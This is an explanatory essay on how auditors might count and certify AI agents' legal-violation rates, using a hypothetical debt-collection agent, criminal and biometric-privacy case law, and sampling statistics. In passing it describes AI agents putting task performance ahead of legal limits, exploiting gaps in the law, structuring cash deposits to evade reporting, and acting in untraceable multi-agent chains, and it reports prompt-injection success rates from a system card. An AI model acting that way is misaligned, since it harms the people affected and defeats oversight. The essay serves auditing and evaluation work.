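# Choosing the denominator for AI agent violation rates: actions, tasks, episodes or users

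## What a certified violation rate says

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions through software tools, such as sending emails or changing records, whereas a chatbot only writes answers. Some of an agent's actions can break the law, and lawyers and statisticians have begun to work out how an auditor could certify, before an agent is deployed, that this will happen only rarely. Such a certificate relies on a violation rate, which is the number of violations divided by a number of units, such as actions, tasks, users or hours. A violation is an act, pattern of acts or omission that would be unlawful if a human did it. The choice of unit, called the denominator, can change the rate a thousandfold without any change in what the agent does.

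In a hypothetical example, 1,000 debt-collection agencies use an AI agent to pursue overdue accounts. Only the agencies count as users, although debtors bear most of the harm. Each agency runs the agent 20 times a month, and each run, from start to stop, is an episode. In each episode the agent completes 10 tasks, such as handling one debtor's account, and each task takes 10 actions, such as sending an email or correcting a balance. The agent therefore takes 2,000,000 actions a month. It commits an average of 20 violations a month, for instance by sending a letter that threatens a lawsuit the agency doesn't intend to bring.

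| Unit | Units per month | Violations per unit | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 2,000,000 | 1 per 100,000 | 0.001% |
| Task | 200,000 | 1 per 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Episode | 20,000 | 1 per 1,000 | 0.1% |
| User | 1,000 | 1 per 50 | 2% |

All four rows describe the same 20 violations. A vendor would presumably advertise the first rate and a consumer group the last, and both would be accurate. The last rate is also implicitly per month. Over a year, the same conduct produces 240 violations among the same 1,000 agencies, or about 1 for every 4 users, while the other three rates stay the same.

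These rates are incidences, meaning violations divided by units. The other common measure is prevalence, the share of units with at least one violation. If the month's 20 violations fall on 20 different agencies, both measures are 20 per 1,000 users. If one badly configured agency accounts for all 20, the incidence is still 20 per 1,000 but the prevalence drops to 1 per 1,000. Prevalence never exceeds incidence, and the gap widens as violations cluster in the same episode, user or scenario. A test that marks each episode pass or fail gives an auditor the prevalence, and the auditor can't calculate the incidence without knowing how many violations the failed episodes contained.

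### Why a duty to obey the law needs a number

The case for certifying agents draws heavily on *Law-Following AI* (2025), by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and co-authors. They argue that AI agents should refuse to break the law even when their principals want them to, and that the law should require agents to be designed this way in high-stakes settings, especially government. They contrast such an agent with an "AI henchman", which is loyal to its principal and obeys the law only when breaking it would hurt the principal.

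*Law-Following AI* proposes testing an agent before deployment and allowing its use only if it reaches "some minimal score". It argues that suing someone after the agent has acted works badly where it matters most, because immunity rules shield governments and officials from many suits and because a capable agent's lawbreaking may be hard to detect. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a shorter statement of the case, sketches one way to require such a test, in which Congress would fund government AI agents only if the government first proves them law-following by "a specified evaluation method". Other ideas in *Law-Following AI* depend on the same test, including AI chips that will not run an agent without a certificate.

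Instructing a model to obey the law cannot replace the test. Leading developers already give this instruction, but according to the article, it is unclear how well the models comply. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026), which introduces a benchmark based on US copyright law, reports that agents tend to put task performance ahead of legal constraints.

*Law-Following AI* gives no violation rate and no unit for measuring one. Its percentages come from tests of legal knowledge, such as GPT-4's 82.2% on applying legal rules to facts, and a model can know a rule and still break it. More than forty scholars met in Cambridge in August 2025 to discuss the proposal, but that meeting produced no rate either. In *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) write that the policy needs a method for judging whether an agent is sufficiently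 law-following, but they do not define "sufficiently".

The nearest thing to a rate in the proceedings is a proposed standard of care, under which an AI behaves unreasonably if it causes injury more often than "the combined incident rate for all actors", human and AI, engaged in the same type of conduct. This standard counts injuries rather than violations, and again it doesn't specify a denominator. If a human collector sends 40 letters a day and the agent sends 4,000, the agent could cause a tenth as many injuries as the human per letter but ten times as many per working day.

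A threshold of zero would avoid the problem, since zero is the same in every unit, but nobody in this discussion wants perfect obedience to every law. *Law-Following AI* asks when an agent should be able to take an action it predicts may be unlawful, and tentatively answers "probably not 'never'", at least for some laws. It can be hard to predict how a law will apply to the facts, and legal systems probably need some disobedience to evolve. The workshop report adds that people chafe at perfect enforcement even of laws they approve of, such as traffic laws. Allowing an agent to knowingly run legal risk is different from tolerating a certain rate of violations, but an agent with that latitude will end up with a rate above zero.

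A low rate also would not show that the agent does no harm. In the Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, O'Keefe calls gaps in the law a "significant limitation" of the earlier proposal, because clever AIs will be good at finding them. Harm done through these gaps is lawful, so the numerator excludes it.

### The parts of a certificate

A usable certificate for the collection agent might state, with 95% confidence, that version 3 commits no more than 1 violation per 100,000 actions when it collects consumer debts in the United States. The unit is the action. The certified threshold, the highest rate the certificate allows, is 1 per 100,000. The range of situations is version 3 collecting American consumer debts, so the certificate doesn't cover a new version, or the same version collecting business debts in France.

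The 95% describes the audit procedure, meaning that an agent whose true rate is above the threshold has at most a 5% chance of passing. Zhang and Kang, in *Certifying LLM Agent Risks in Diverse Scenarios*, use the standard form, in which the true risk is at or below the certified bound with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the tolerated chance of error. Their unit is one input to the agent together with its output. In a test on programming problems, 14.2% of outputs were unsafe, counting code that merely failed to compile. The certified bound, calculated with a general statistical tool called Hoeffding's inequality, was 17.1%. The certificate must use the higher figure because the sample may understate the true risk.

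Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, arrives at a similar list from auditing practice. A claim about an agent is auditable only if four things are settled before any verdict: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would decide the matter (with a named writer for each), and the decision rule. "Our agent is safe" is too vague to audit. "A person approves every external email" can be narrowed to the auditable claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March complied with version 3 of a particular policy. One proven exception would make that claim false. Zhao deliberately leaves out sampling, but a rate certificate usually relies on a sample and allows some exceptions, so it also needs a threshold and a confidence level.

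Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose dividing the work of setting and checking such a threshold between a public authority and the developer. They object that the EU's AI Act and its counterparts elsewhere require acceptable risk without quantifying it. In their scheme, the authority first fixes δ, the highest acceptable failure probability (Zhang and Kang use δ for something else), and ε, the domain of inputs over which the system must behave. Neither follows from engineering. They compare δ to a speed limit, which reflects the accidents a society will accept in exchange for mobility, and to the aviation norm of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The developer then uses statistical tools to compute an upper bound on the system's true failure rate at a stated confidence, without needing access to its internals. The system passes if and only if the bound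 is no higher than δ.

Levy and Perl's worked case is a camera system that brakes a car for pedestrians. The tester takes images that the system classifies correctly, adds random glare, lens scratches or sensor noise within ε, and estimates how often such a disturbance would produce a wrong answer. The bound is the average over the images plus a margin for sampling error, so it is a probability per disturbed image. They compare it, without conversion, to a threshold of one in a billion per operational hour. At ten images a second, the camera would classify 36,000 an hour, so a system that just met one in a billion per image could fail up to 36,000 times as often as the hourly threshold allows. Levy and Perl do weight each kind of disturbance by how often the car meets it, but noise that is always present gets a weight of 1, so the weights look like shares of driving time and don't account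 for the number of images.

When an agent acts many times, whether it passes depends on the unit. Suppose an authority applied the scheme to debt collection and fixed δ at 1 in 10,000 without specifying the unit. The collection agent's violation rate would be a tenth of the limit per action, exactly at the limit per task, ten times the limit per episode and 200 times the limit per user. Levy and Perl also concede that a statistical assumption behind their tools often fails for language models, so the tools may not carry over to agents. The two-stage structure could, provided the authority fixes the unit along with δ in the first stage.

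Some certification schemes are looser still. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a gate that approves an agent for production if it passes at least 95% of its simulations, sends it to a human reviewer if it passes between 80% and 95%, and blocks it below that. The gate uses the observed pass rate without a confidence level, and the unit is whatever one simulation happens to contain. If a simulation were the size of one of the collection agent's episodes, a 95% pass rate would allow 1,000 bad episodes a month.

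### What a clean audit supports

Suppose an auditor watches the collection agent for a while and finds nothing wrong. If the true rate is p per action, and the actions are independent of one another, then the probability of n clean actions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor wants the largest p that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

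*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) uses the same expression, with a general error level in place of 0.05, for audits of automated fraud decisions. At an error level of 0.05 and for large n, the expression is very nearly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is 2.996. This gives the rule of three: zero violations in n independent units supports, at 95% confidence, a rate no higher than about 3/n. For example, 300,000 independent actions without a violation support a certified rate of at most 1 per 100,000. At 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, and the auditor needs about 460,000 actions. Because 3/n never reaches zero, this method cannot certify a violation rate of zero, however long the audit.

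Hoeffding's inequality, which Levy and Perl use, would require roughly 15 billion clean actions for the same certificate because it doesn't take advantage of violations being rare.

Even the smaller test is hard to pass. An agent whose true rate is exactly 1 violation per 100,000 actions will on average commit three violations in 300,000 actions, and has only a one in twenty chance of committing none. To have a 90% chance of a clean audit, its true rate has to be about 1 per 2.85 million, some 28 times lower than the certified rate. An auditor can plan a longer test that allows some violations, for example a single violation in about 474,000 actions, but has to choose that rule beforehand. Extending the audit after finding a violation, until the agent passes, breaks the 95% guarantee.

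Medicine has used this 3/n rule for decades. A trial of 1,500 patients with no cases of a side effect supports a risk below 1 in 500. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that, for side effects no trial participant had, the 3/n figure may suggest a frequency well above the real one. The figure is an upper bound, and in a small trial it is high however safe the drug is. According to *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals*, the right probability calculation is binomial if the denominator counts patients and Poisson if it counts patient-years. A certified violation rate per hour of agent operation would use the Poisson calculation, though with zero events both give an upper bound of about 3 divided by the amount observed.

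The number of deployment attempts that a clean test record can certify also depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of dangerous multi-step tasks, in which an evaluator starts the agent at each of several milestones and records whether it reaches the next. Suppose the agent fails all ten attempts at each of four milestones, and the evaluator wants to certify with 97.5% confidence that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task. If every failure in deployment sends the agent back to the beginning, the 40 failures cover up to 169 attempts. If the agent keeps the milestones it has passed, the same failures cover only 10. Both figures assume that the agent's chances at each step are no better in deployment than in the test, which the test cannot check.

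The range of situations also includes time. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* subtracts an allowance for drift, meaning change in the risk since the auditor gathered the evidence, from the threshold. If an authority thinks the collection agent's rate may have risen by half a violation per 100,000 actions, the audit has to show that the rate was below the remaining half, which takes 600,000 clean actions instead of 300,000. If the allowance is as large as the threshold, no clean sample is large enough.

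*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who review medical studies, recommends asking two questions about any report of zero events. The first is how many patients were studied and for how long, and the second is how thorough the detection methods were. The rule of three addresses the first question. The second matters because if the auditor searches the collection agent's letters for threats but never checks whether the debtor had already paid, the audit can find no violations in 300,000 actions even though some occurred.

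## What counts as one violation

The collection agent's rates all have the same numerator, 20 violations a month, and that number depends on what counts as one violation. Lawyers count acts, victims, days or whole schemes, depending on the statute, and the totals for the same conduct can differ by a factor of a thousand.

Strictly speaking, an AI agent can't commit a violation. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, points out that legal duties fall on persons and AI agents are not persons, so saying they should follow the law is a bit like saying cows should. Defining a violation as something that would be unlawful for a human avoids this problem, but a certifier still has to work out how many violations the human would have committed, and courts have long disagreed about how to count them.

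### The unit of prosecution

In criminal law, the "unit of prosecution" is the amount of conduct that makes up one offense. The standard illustration is the U.S. Supreme Court case *Bell v. United States* (1955). The Mann Act made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to transport "any woman or girl" between states for prostitution. Bell had taken two women on the same trip in the same vehicle. Prosecutors charged him with one count for each woman. He pleaded guilty to both, then argued that he had committed only one offense. The trial court sentenced him to two and a half years on each count, one after the other. The appeals court upheld the sentences, reasoning that the journey was a single act but the unlawful purpose was personal to each woman.

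The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Frankfurter's opinion conceded that a good lawyer could reasonably reach either reading. Congress could have made each woman a separate unit, and had no difficulty saying so when it wanted to, but the Mann Act did not specify the unit. The Court therefore resolved the doubt "against turning a single transaction into multiple offenses". Three justices dissented. Justice Minton argued that the statute's purpose was to protect the individual woman, and that Congress surely did not mean to make things easier for someone who transported women "by the bus load".

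*Bell* left other versions of the problem open. An opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *McCray v. U.S.* (1972) raises the questions of whether several inducements to the same woman are several offenses, and whether a couple traveling the country in one continuous enterprise commits a new offense at every state line.

With one command, the collection agent could email the same false threat of a lawsuit to 500 debtors. That might be one violation by analogy with the majority in *Bell*, and it would be 500 by analogy with Minton's dissent. The majority's tie-breaker is meant to spare defendants a punishment that Congress did not clearly authorize, but a certifier isn't punishing anyone. If a certifier resolves doubts by counting low, the agent passes more easily and any mistake harms the debtors. That is a decent reason for a certifier to lean toward the higher count, as long as developers know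 the rule beforehand.

### Fingerprint scans at White Castle

In Illinois, billions of dollars depended on the same question. The state's Biometric Information Privacy Act, in effect since 2008, forbids companies to collect or disclose biometric data, such as fingerprints, without consent. The restaurant chain White Castle required employees to scan their fingerprints to open their pay stubs and computers, and an outside vendor verified each scan. According to Justia's summary of *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc*, the plaintiff had worked there since 2004, but the company did not ask for her consent until 2018. She sued on behalf of all its Illinois employees.

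White Castle replied that she was too late, because her claim had arisen in 2008, with the first scan after the Act took effect. But if every scan gave rise to a new claim, her claims over the recent scans were still in time. The federal appeals court hearing the case put the question to the Illinois Supreme Court, which ruled on February 17, 2023. The justices held by four votes to three that a separate claim accrues each time a company unlawfully scans or transmits someone's biometric data, according to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc* (2023). The majority relied on the ordinary meaning of "collect" and "capture", since a company can do either with the same fingerprint more than once, as the Federalist Society's *Biometric Privacy Ruling at Illinois Supreme Court Could Cost White Castle Billions* explains.

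Illinois's biometric privacy law allows damages "for each violation", $1,000 if it was negligent and $5,000 if it was intentional or reckless. White Castle estimated that the class might include as many as 9,500 current and former employees and that damages might exceed $17 billion, a figure repeated in McDermott Will & Emery's *Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) Update*. That is about $1.8 million per employee, or roughly 1,800 scans each at $1,000 per scan. Counting one negligent violation per employee would reduce the total to $9.5 million.

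The Illinois court observed that damages under the Act seemed to be discretionary and invited the legislature to clarify its intent. In July 2023 the court denied a rehearing but, according to Snyder, issued a modified opinion that included a dissent. The legislature responded with an amendment that took effect on August 2, 2024. A company that collects the same biometric data from the same person by the same method more than once now commits "a single violation", for which that person can recover at most once. A parallel clause covers repeated disclosure.

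The amendment did not specify whether it applied to pending lawsuits, and judges disagreed. In November 2024, one judge of a federal district court in Illinois ruled that it did (*Gregg*, November 13) and another judge of the same court ruled that it did not (*Schwartz*, November 22), according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *Federal Court Rules That Amendments to Illinois BIPA Statute Apply Retroactively*. By the time *Gregg* reached the appeals court, the district court had reversed its position. *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per-Scan Recovery Held Retroactive*, by the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, reports that at least three district courts and several state courts ruled against retroactivity.

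On April 1, 2026, the Seventh Circuit held in *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2026) that the amendment applies to pending cases, a ruling that binds the federal courts under it. The court reasoned that Illinois courts apply changes in remedies to pending cases, and that the legislature had rewritten only the section on damages. Reginald Clay, a truck driver, alleged that a railroad had scanned his fingerprints about 1,500 times. If the violations were intentional, he could have received $7.5 million under the old text and at most $5,000 under the new one.

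The plaintiffs objected that reducing thousands of violations to one must be a substantive change. The court replied that *Cothron* had decided only when claims accrue, for the purpose of time limits, and had never interpreted "violation" in the damages section. On that reading, the common summary of *Cothron*, that every scan is a separate violation, overstates the ruling. *Clay* may not settle the question, because it is a federal court's prediction of Illinois law. Thompson Coburn's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* noted that Illinois appellate courts had not yet addressed the issue.

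On the Seventh Circuit's reading, Clay's 1,500 scans can be 1,500 claims for deciding whether he sued in time and still be one violation for deciding what he can recover. Neither count was designed to measure how often something goes wrong, and a certifier who uses one has to say which. The Act also covers voiceprints. Suppose the collection agent identified 100 Illinois debtors by voiceprint, without consent, on five calls each in one month. With its usual 20 violations, the agent would have 520 if the certifier counts captures and 120 if the certifier counts people. Over 2,000,000 actions, those are rates of 26 and 6 per 100,000, so the agent would exceed a certificate's threshold of 10 only if the certifier counts captures.

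### Violations with no unlawful action

Each act in *Bell* and *Cothron* was unlawful on its own, but some violations consist of a pattern or an omission. An auditor who samples the collection agent's actions and checks whether each one broke the law will miss these.

Under Regulation F, the federal rule on debt collection, a collector who calls someone more than seven times in seven days about one debt is presumed to violate the ban on harassing calls. The same presumption applies to a call made within seven days after a conversation with that person about the debt. The collector can try to rebut either presumption. If the collection agent politely calls a debtor eight times in a week about one real debt, an auditor who judges the calls individually will mark all eight as lawful.

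Even an auditor who knows the rule will probably miss the violation in a random sample of actions. If one action in ten is sampled, the chance that the sample includes all eight calls is 1 in 100 million, and even if half are sampled it is 1 in 256. Reading whole episodes can also miss the violation, because each agency runs the agent about five times a week and the eight calls could be spread over four episodes, with two in each. The auditor needs the complete call log for each debt, including calls by the agency's human staff, since five calls by the agent and three by a person also make eight.

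The auditor then has to decide how many violations to count in a long pattern of calls. Suppose the agent calls one debtor twice a day for 28 days, making 56 calls. That is one violation if the auditor counts the whole campaign once, and four if the auditor counts each separate seven-day period. It is 49 if the auditor counts every call that exceeds the limit for the preceding seven days, because only the first seven calls are within the limit. With the agent's other 20 violations, the month's total is 21, 24 or 69.

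Several actions that would each be legal alone can together make up one violation. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and federal law forbids anyone to split up transactions in order to evade the report, an offense known as structuring. Suppose one agency has taken in $24,000 in cash, and the agent, which schedules trips to the bank, books three deposits of $8,000 on three different days. The deposits are legal if those are simply the days the courier comes, but they are structuring if the agent split them up to evade the report. Evidence of that purpose might be an instruction from weeks earlier to keep deposits under the limit, or a line in the model's written reasoning, and an auditor who reads only the tool calls would see neither. In *United States v. Davenport* (1991), a federal appeals court treated the structuring, rather than the individual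 deposit, as the unit of the crime. By that standard, the agent committed one violation if it meant to evade the report, but an auditor who judged each deposit separately would count none, and one who flagged every deposit would count three.

A failure to file a report leaves no action to sample. A US business that receives more than $10,000 in cash in one transaction generally has to report it to the government within 15 days. If a debtor pays $12,000 in cash and the agent, which keeps the agency's books, never files the report, an auditor could read all 2,000,000 of the month's actions without finding the violation. The auditor instead has to list every payment over the limit and look for the matching report. The same method would catch the agent failing to send a debtor the written details of the debt, which collectors must usually do within five days of first contact. The number of reports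 that came due, a kind of opportunity, is also a more natural denominator for this violation than the number of actions.

An omission can also continue over time. A report that is 60 days late is one violation if the auditor counts reports and 60 if the auditor counts days, as the penalty section of the Clean Water Act does for pollution.

### Violations divided among several agents

If eight copies of the collection agent each call the same debtor once in a week, no copy comes near the limit, but together they exceed it. It seems fairly clear that the auditor should add up the calls and count one violation, because the rule limits calls by the collector, the copies all work for the same agency, and the certificate covers a version of the agent rather than a single copy.

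Deciding what counts as one violation gets harder when the agents come from different companies. Srinivasan (2026) argues that the liability rules now being developed assume a single agent, whereas in current systems a primary agent often splits a request among specialized agents, many of them built by other firms.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the problem of counting AIs with a story set in 2030. A user lets Claude improve a slow internet connection. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself, some of which consult a service based on a GPT model, while a group of small Qwen models probes the router and an Alexa device coordinates with them all. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defense contractor's access points, which is a federal crime. The Qwen models no longer exist. An AI that identified itself as a particular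 build of Claude approved the routing, and nobody claims it. The Claudes alone could be counted as 18 actors, one, or something in between.

Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identification, which ties each action to a responsible human, from "thick" identification, which sorts the AIs themselves into stable actors with coherent goals so that legal penalties fall on the right one. An auditor who certifies agents mostly doesn't need thick identification, because counting violations doesn't require knowing whether two copies are one actor. Thin identification isn't quite enough, though, because the auditor also needs to know which model and version took each action. In the story, that record is missing or unreliable, so an auditor would have a violation but no certificate to assign it to.

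Even with perfect records, the auditor has to decide how to count a violation that several agents share. Suppose a primary agent orders a letter, another company's agent writes a false threat into it, and a third company's agent sends it. If the auditor splits the violation equally, counting a third against each agent, an agent that always works in teams of ten will look ten times safer than it is. If the auditor counts it only against the sender, a developer could improve its agent's record by sending risky letters through another company's agent. A certificate should probably count the full violation against every participant, since the buyer wants to know how often this agent takes part in breaking the law. The counts will then add up to more than the number of violations, but this only matters if someone sums them across certificates. This rule is harsh on an agent that merely delivered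 a sealed message, so a certifier might exempt agents that had no way of seeing the problem.

Arbel and colleagues propose the "Algorithmic Corporation" or A-corp, a company that humans own and AIs run. An A-corp could hold property and be sued, and each of its corporate actions would carry a secure digital certificate. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026), a short account of the proposal, adds that the owners would have to disclose themselves and that changes of ownership would be public. A certifier could then count violations per A-corp, regardless of how many AIs it contains. But an AI would need the certificate for acts like signing a contract or taking out a loan, not for sending a threatening email or joining a neighbor's network, so many violations would carry no certificate. An A-corp would own the computing power its AIs run on, which gives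 courts something to seize, but someone would still have to trace those violations back to it.

### Attempts and completed acts

Suppose a software filter checks the collection agent's letters before they go out, and in one month it stops 180 unlawful letters and misses 20. If we count only completed acts, the agent's rate is the usual 1 violation per 100,000 actions. If we also count attempts, the rate is 1 per 10,000.

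Federal law has no general offense of attempting a crime, so an attempt is punishable only if the particular statute covers it, as the structuring statute does. Statutes also differ on when a violation is complete. Under the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, a collector who threatens a lawsuit it doesn't intend to bring has broken the law even if the debtor doesn't believe the threat and pays nothing, so an auditor who counted only threats that caused a loss would undercount violations. But a letter that the filter blocked before it reached the debtor has not threatened anyone.

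Debtors experience only completed acts, and these fit the word "violation" better than blocked attempts do. But a rate based on completed acts measures the agent and the filter together. If an agency switches the filter off, or the filter fails for a month, the agent commits 200 violations instead of 20 with no change in its own behavior. So a certificate based on completed acts should name the filter as part of what it covers, and the auditor should publish the number of blocked attempts next to it.

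A test before deployment involves no real debtors, so the auditor has to judge what each letter would have done outside the test. Testing without the filter would tend to produce a higher rate than testing with it. An auditor who counts attempts also needs to know where an attempt begins. Many American criminal codes require a substantial step beyond mere preparation for an act to count as an attempt. A workable version for an agent is to treat a discarded draft as preparation and a letter submitted to the mail tool as an attempt. If the filter rejects the letter and the agent rewords and resubmits it five times, the certifier also has to choose whether to count one attempted letter or six attempts.

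### A counting rule for certifiers

A certifier could adopt something like this:

- Count one violation for each legal provision broken and each person it protects, once a month. If the provision sets its own time window, count once for each separate window.
- If the provision protects no particular person, count each report that is missing or each sum of money that someone split.
- Judge patterns and omissions from complete records, and date each violation to the moment it became complete, such as the eighth call or the missed deadline.
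- Charge the violation once to each certified agent that took part, however many copies were involved.
- List blocked attempts separately, and add them to the total only if the law itself punishes the attempt.

| Conduct of the collection agent | Unlawful actions, judged one at a time | Violations under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One command emails a false threat to 500 debtors | 1 | 500 |
| Voiceprints of 100 debtors captured on five calls each | 500 | 100 |
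| 56 calls to one debtor in 28 days | 0 | 4 |
| Eight copies each call one debtor once in a week | 0 | 1 |
| $24,000 in cash split into three deposits to avoid a report | 0 | 1 |
| A cash report never filed | 0 | 1 |

The rule is fairly easy to apply, but it undercounts repeated violations against the same person. An agent that sends 30 false threats to one debtor in a month gets one violation, while an agent that sends one each to 30 debtors gets 30. A developer could lower its count by letting the agent threaten the same people repeatedly. American debt-collection law limits the weight of repetition in a similar way, since it caps a debtor's damages beyond actual losses at $1,000 per lawsuit. Counting every letter would fix this, but then one stuck loop that sends 1,000 copies of a letter to one address could outweigh everything else the agent does.

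Another weakness is that provisions can overlap. One false threat of a lawsuit breaks both the specific ban on empty threats and the general ban on deceiving debtors. The Supreme Court's test in *Blockburger v. United States* (1932) treats two provisions as separate offenses only if each requires proof of a fact that the other does not. A certifier could use this test, though lawyers regularly disagree about how it applies.

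This counting rule also fits poorly with the rule of three, which applies when an audit finds no violations and treats each action as a trial that either is or isn't a violation. Under the counting rule, one action can contain 500 violations, eight actions can together make up one, and a missing report belongs to no action. The number of violations divided by the number of actions is still a valid average, but the auditor can't use it in the formula as a proportion.

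Someone still has to decide, case by case, whether the agency has rebutted the presumption about calls or the three deposits had an innocent explanation. Two competent auditors with the same logs might report 15 violations and 25, on either side of a threshold of 20. Before relying on either figure, a certifier would want both auditors to count the same sample of logs independently, and to see how much their counts differ.

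## Rates per action and per opportunity

The simplest way to turn a count of violations into a rate is to divide it by the number of actions the agent took. An action is one step with an effect outside the model, usually a call to a software tool. The collection agent's rate is 1 violation per 100,000 actions.

Software logs each tool call with the time, the tool's name and the text the agent passed to it, so an auditor who finds a false threat can point to the line where it was sent. Nobody has to judge where one task ended and the next began. The rate also makes it easy to project the number of violations. If the agencies expect 3,000,000 actions next month, they should expect about 30 violations, provided the mix of work stays the same.

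Counting actions also gives large samples, but this helps less than it seems to, because the rate per action is correspondingly lower than the rate per episode. The agent takes four and a half days to produce 300,000 actions, enough for a clean audit to support a certificate of 1 per 100,000. Certifying 1 per 1,000 episodes takes just as long, since the roughly 3,000 clean episodes required contain the same 300,000 actions. Sampling by action does give the auditor more flexibility, because it is easier to draw 300 single actions from each of the 1,000 agencies than to read whole episodes from a few of them.

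### What the software logs as one action

An agent's model runs inside a scaffold, the software that passes the model's instructions to the tools and returns the results. The number of actions a job takes depends on the scaffold and on how the model tends to use it. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on the same 51 jobs, using the same scaffold, OpenHands. Each job was to get the code behind a published research paper running on an empty computer.

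Wang and colleagues counted the work in three units. A step is anything the agent does through the scaffold, including opening or editing a file. A shell command is a line of instructions to the operating system. One line can chain many instructions together, and each of those is a subcommand. The averages per job were:

| Model | Steps | Shell commands | Subcommands |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 44.5 | 37.2 | 178.7 |
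| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 58.7 | 53.3 | 143.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 57.8 | 55.3 | 84.5 |
| Grok-4.20 | 15.2 | 10.4 | 115.3 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 21.7 | 19.9 | 75.3 |

Grok packs about 11 subcommands into each command and Gemini about 1.5. Wang and colleagues measured whether the agents succeeded, not whether they broke the law, but suppose Gemini and Grok had each downloaded ten pirated datasets over the 51 jobs. Gemini took about 2,950 steps and Grok about 780, so Grok's rate per step would be almost four times Gemini's. Gemini ran about 4,310 subcommands and Grok about 5,880, so Grok's rate per subcommand would be about a quarter lower. If an auditor reported only one of these rates, that choice would determine which agent appeared to break the law more often.

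Part of the difference comes from time limits on shell commands. GPT-5.3-Codex set a limit on every command, while Gemini set one on only 2% of its commands. OpenHands often stopped waiting for Gemini's commands before they finished, which made Gemini's logs longer even though it got no more done.

A certifier can make a per-action rate depend less on the agent's scaffold by counting effects, such as letters delivered, calls placed or records changed, instead of instructions. This also helps with bulk commands. If one command emails a false threat to 500 debtors and each email counts as a violation, the rate is 50,000% per command but 100% per email. Some effects are hard to count, since correcting a debtor's balance and address in a single save could be one change or two. Counting effects also leaves out lookups, which can themselves be unlawful, such as pulling a debtor's credit report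 without a legally permitted purpose. A certificate that reports a rate per action should at least name the scaffold, its version and the counting rule.

### Harmless actions in the denominator

If an update makes the collection agent log every step twice, it will have 4,000,000 actions and the same 20 violations. Its rate falls to 1 per 200,000, but no debtor is better off. The rate also falls if the agent takes extra harmless steps, such as looking up a balance it already has. The same doubling of actions would bring an agent with 40 violations a month, twice a limit of 1 per 100,000, within that limit, even if nobody padded the log on purpose.

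Efficiency has the opposite effect. If a better model finishes each task in five actions instead of ten, the agent takes 1,000,000 actions a month, and its 20 violations give a rate of 1 per 50,000 actions. The agent loses its certificate even though it does the same work with the same number of violations.

Agents that struggle tend to take more actions. Wang and colleagues found 2,346 failed commands in the 181 unsuccessful DeployBench runs and 463 in the 74 successful ones, or about 13 per run against 6. The unsuccessful agents more often kept waiting or retrying. If an auditor counted each retry as an action, an agent that got stuck would have a lower violation rate per action than one that finished the job with the same number of violations.

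Some extra steps do prevent violations. An agent that checks for a recent payment before each letter will send fewer false demands, but the checks also count as actions. Its rate per action therefore falls partly because there are fewer violations and partly because there are more actions. The monthly total of violations shows only the first effect.

### Counting only the opportunities

A per-opportunity rate leaves out the harmless actions. It divides the number of violations by the number of opportunities, which are actions or situations in which breaking a given law was possible. If 20,000 of the collection agent's 2,000,000 actions gave it a real chance to break the law, and it did so 20 times, its rate is 1 in 1,000 opportunities. Logging every step twice doesn't lower this rate, because a letter that threatens a lawsuit is one opportunity however many log entries it produces.

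As long as every opportunity is an action, the two rates convert easily:

violations per action = violations per opportunity × share of actions that are opportunities.

For the collection agent, the rate per action is 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 1 per 100,000. This rate may not carry over from one deployment to another, because the share of actions that are opportunities can change. Suppose the current agencies use the agent mainly for bookkeeping, but a new group uses it mainly to write to debtors, so a tenth of its actions are opportunities instead of a hundredth. If the agent behaves as before at each opportunity, its rate per action rises tenfold, to 1 per 10,000, but an auditor's certified rate of 1 in 1,000 opportunities would still be correct.

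Tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, already produce per-opportunity rates. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a test in 129 simulated browser environments, with ten attack attempts in each. Anthropic chose environments in which the agent is certain to see the attack, so every attempt is an opportunity. With extended reasoning and no added safeguards, 3.70% of the attempts succeeded. None succeeded with Anthropic's strongest safeguards.

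The same arithmetic applies when an agent obeys a stranger's hidden instruction, which is misbehavior but not necessarily unlawful. Estimating how often this would happen in use requires knowing how often the agent meets an attack. If the collection agent met 200 such attacks a month, or one in every 10,000 actions, a success rate of 3.7% would mean about seven successful attacks a month. Anthropic's test used high-quality attacks, so everyday attacks might succeed less often.

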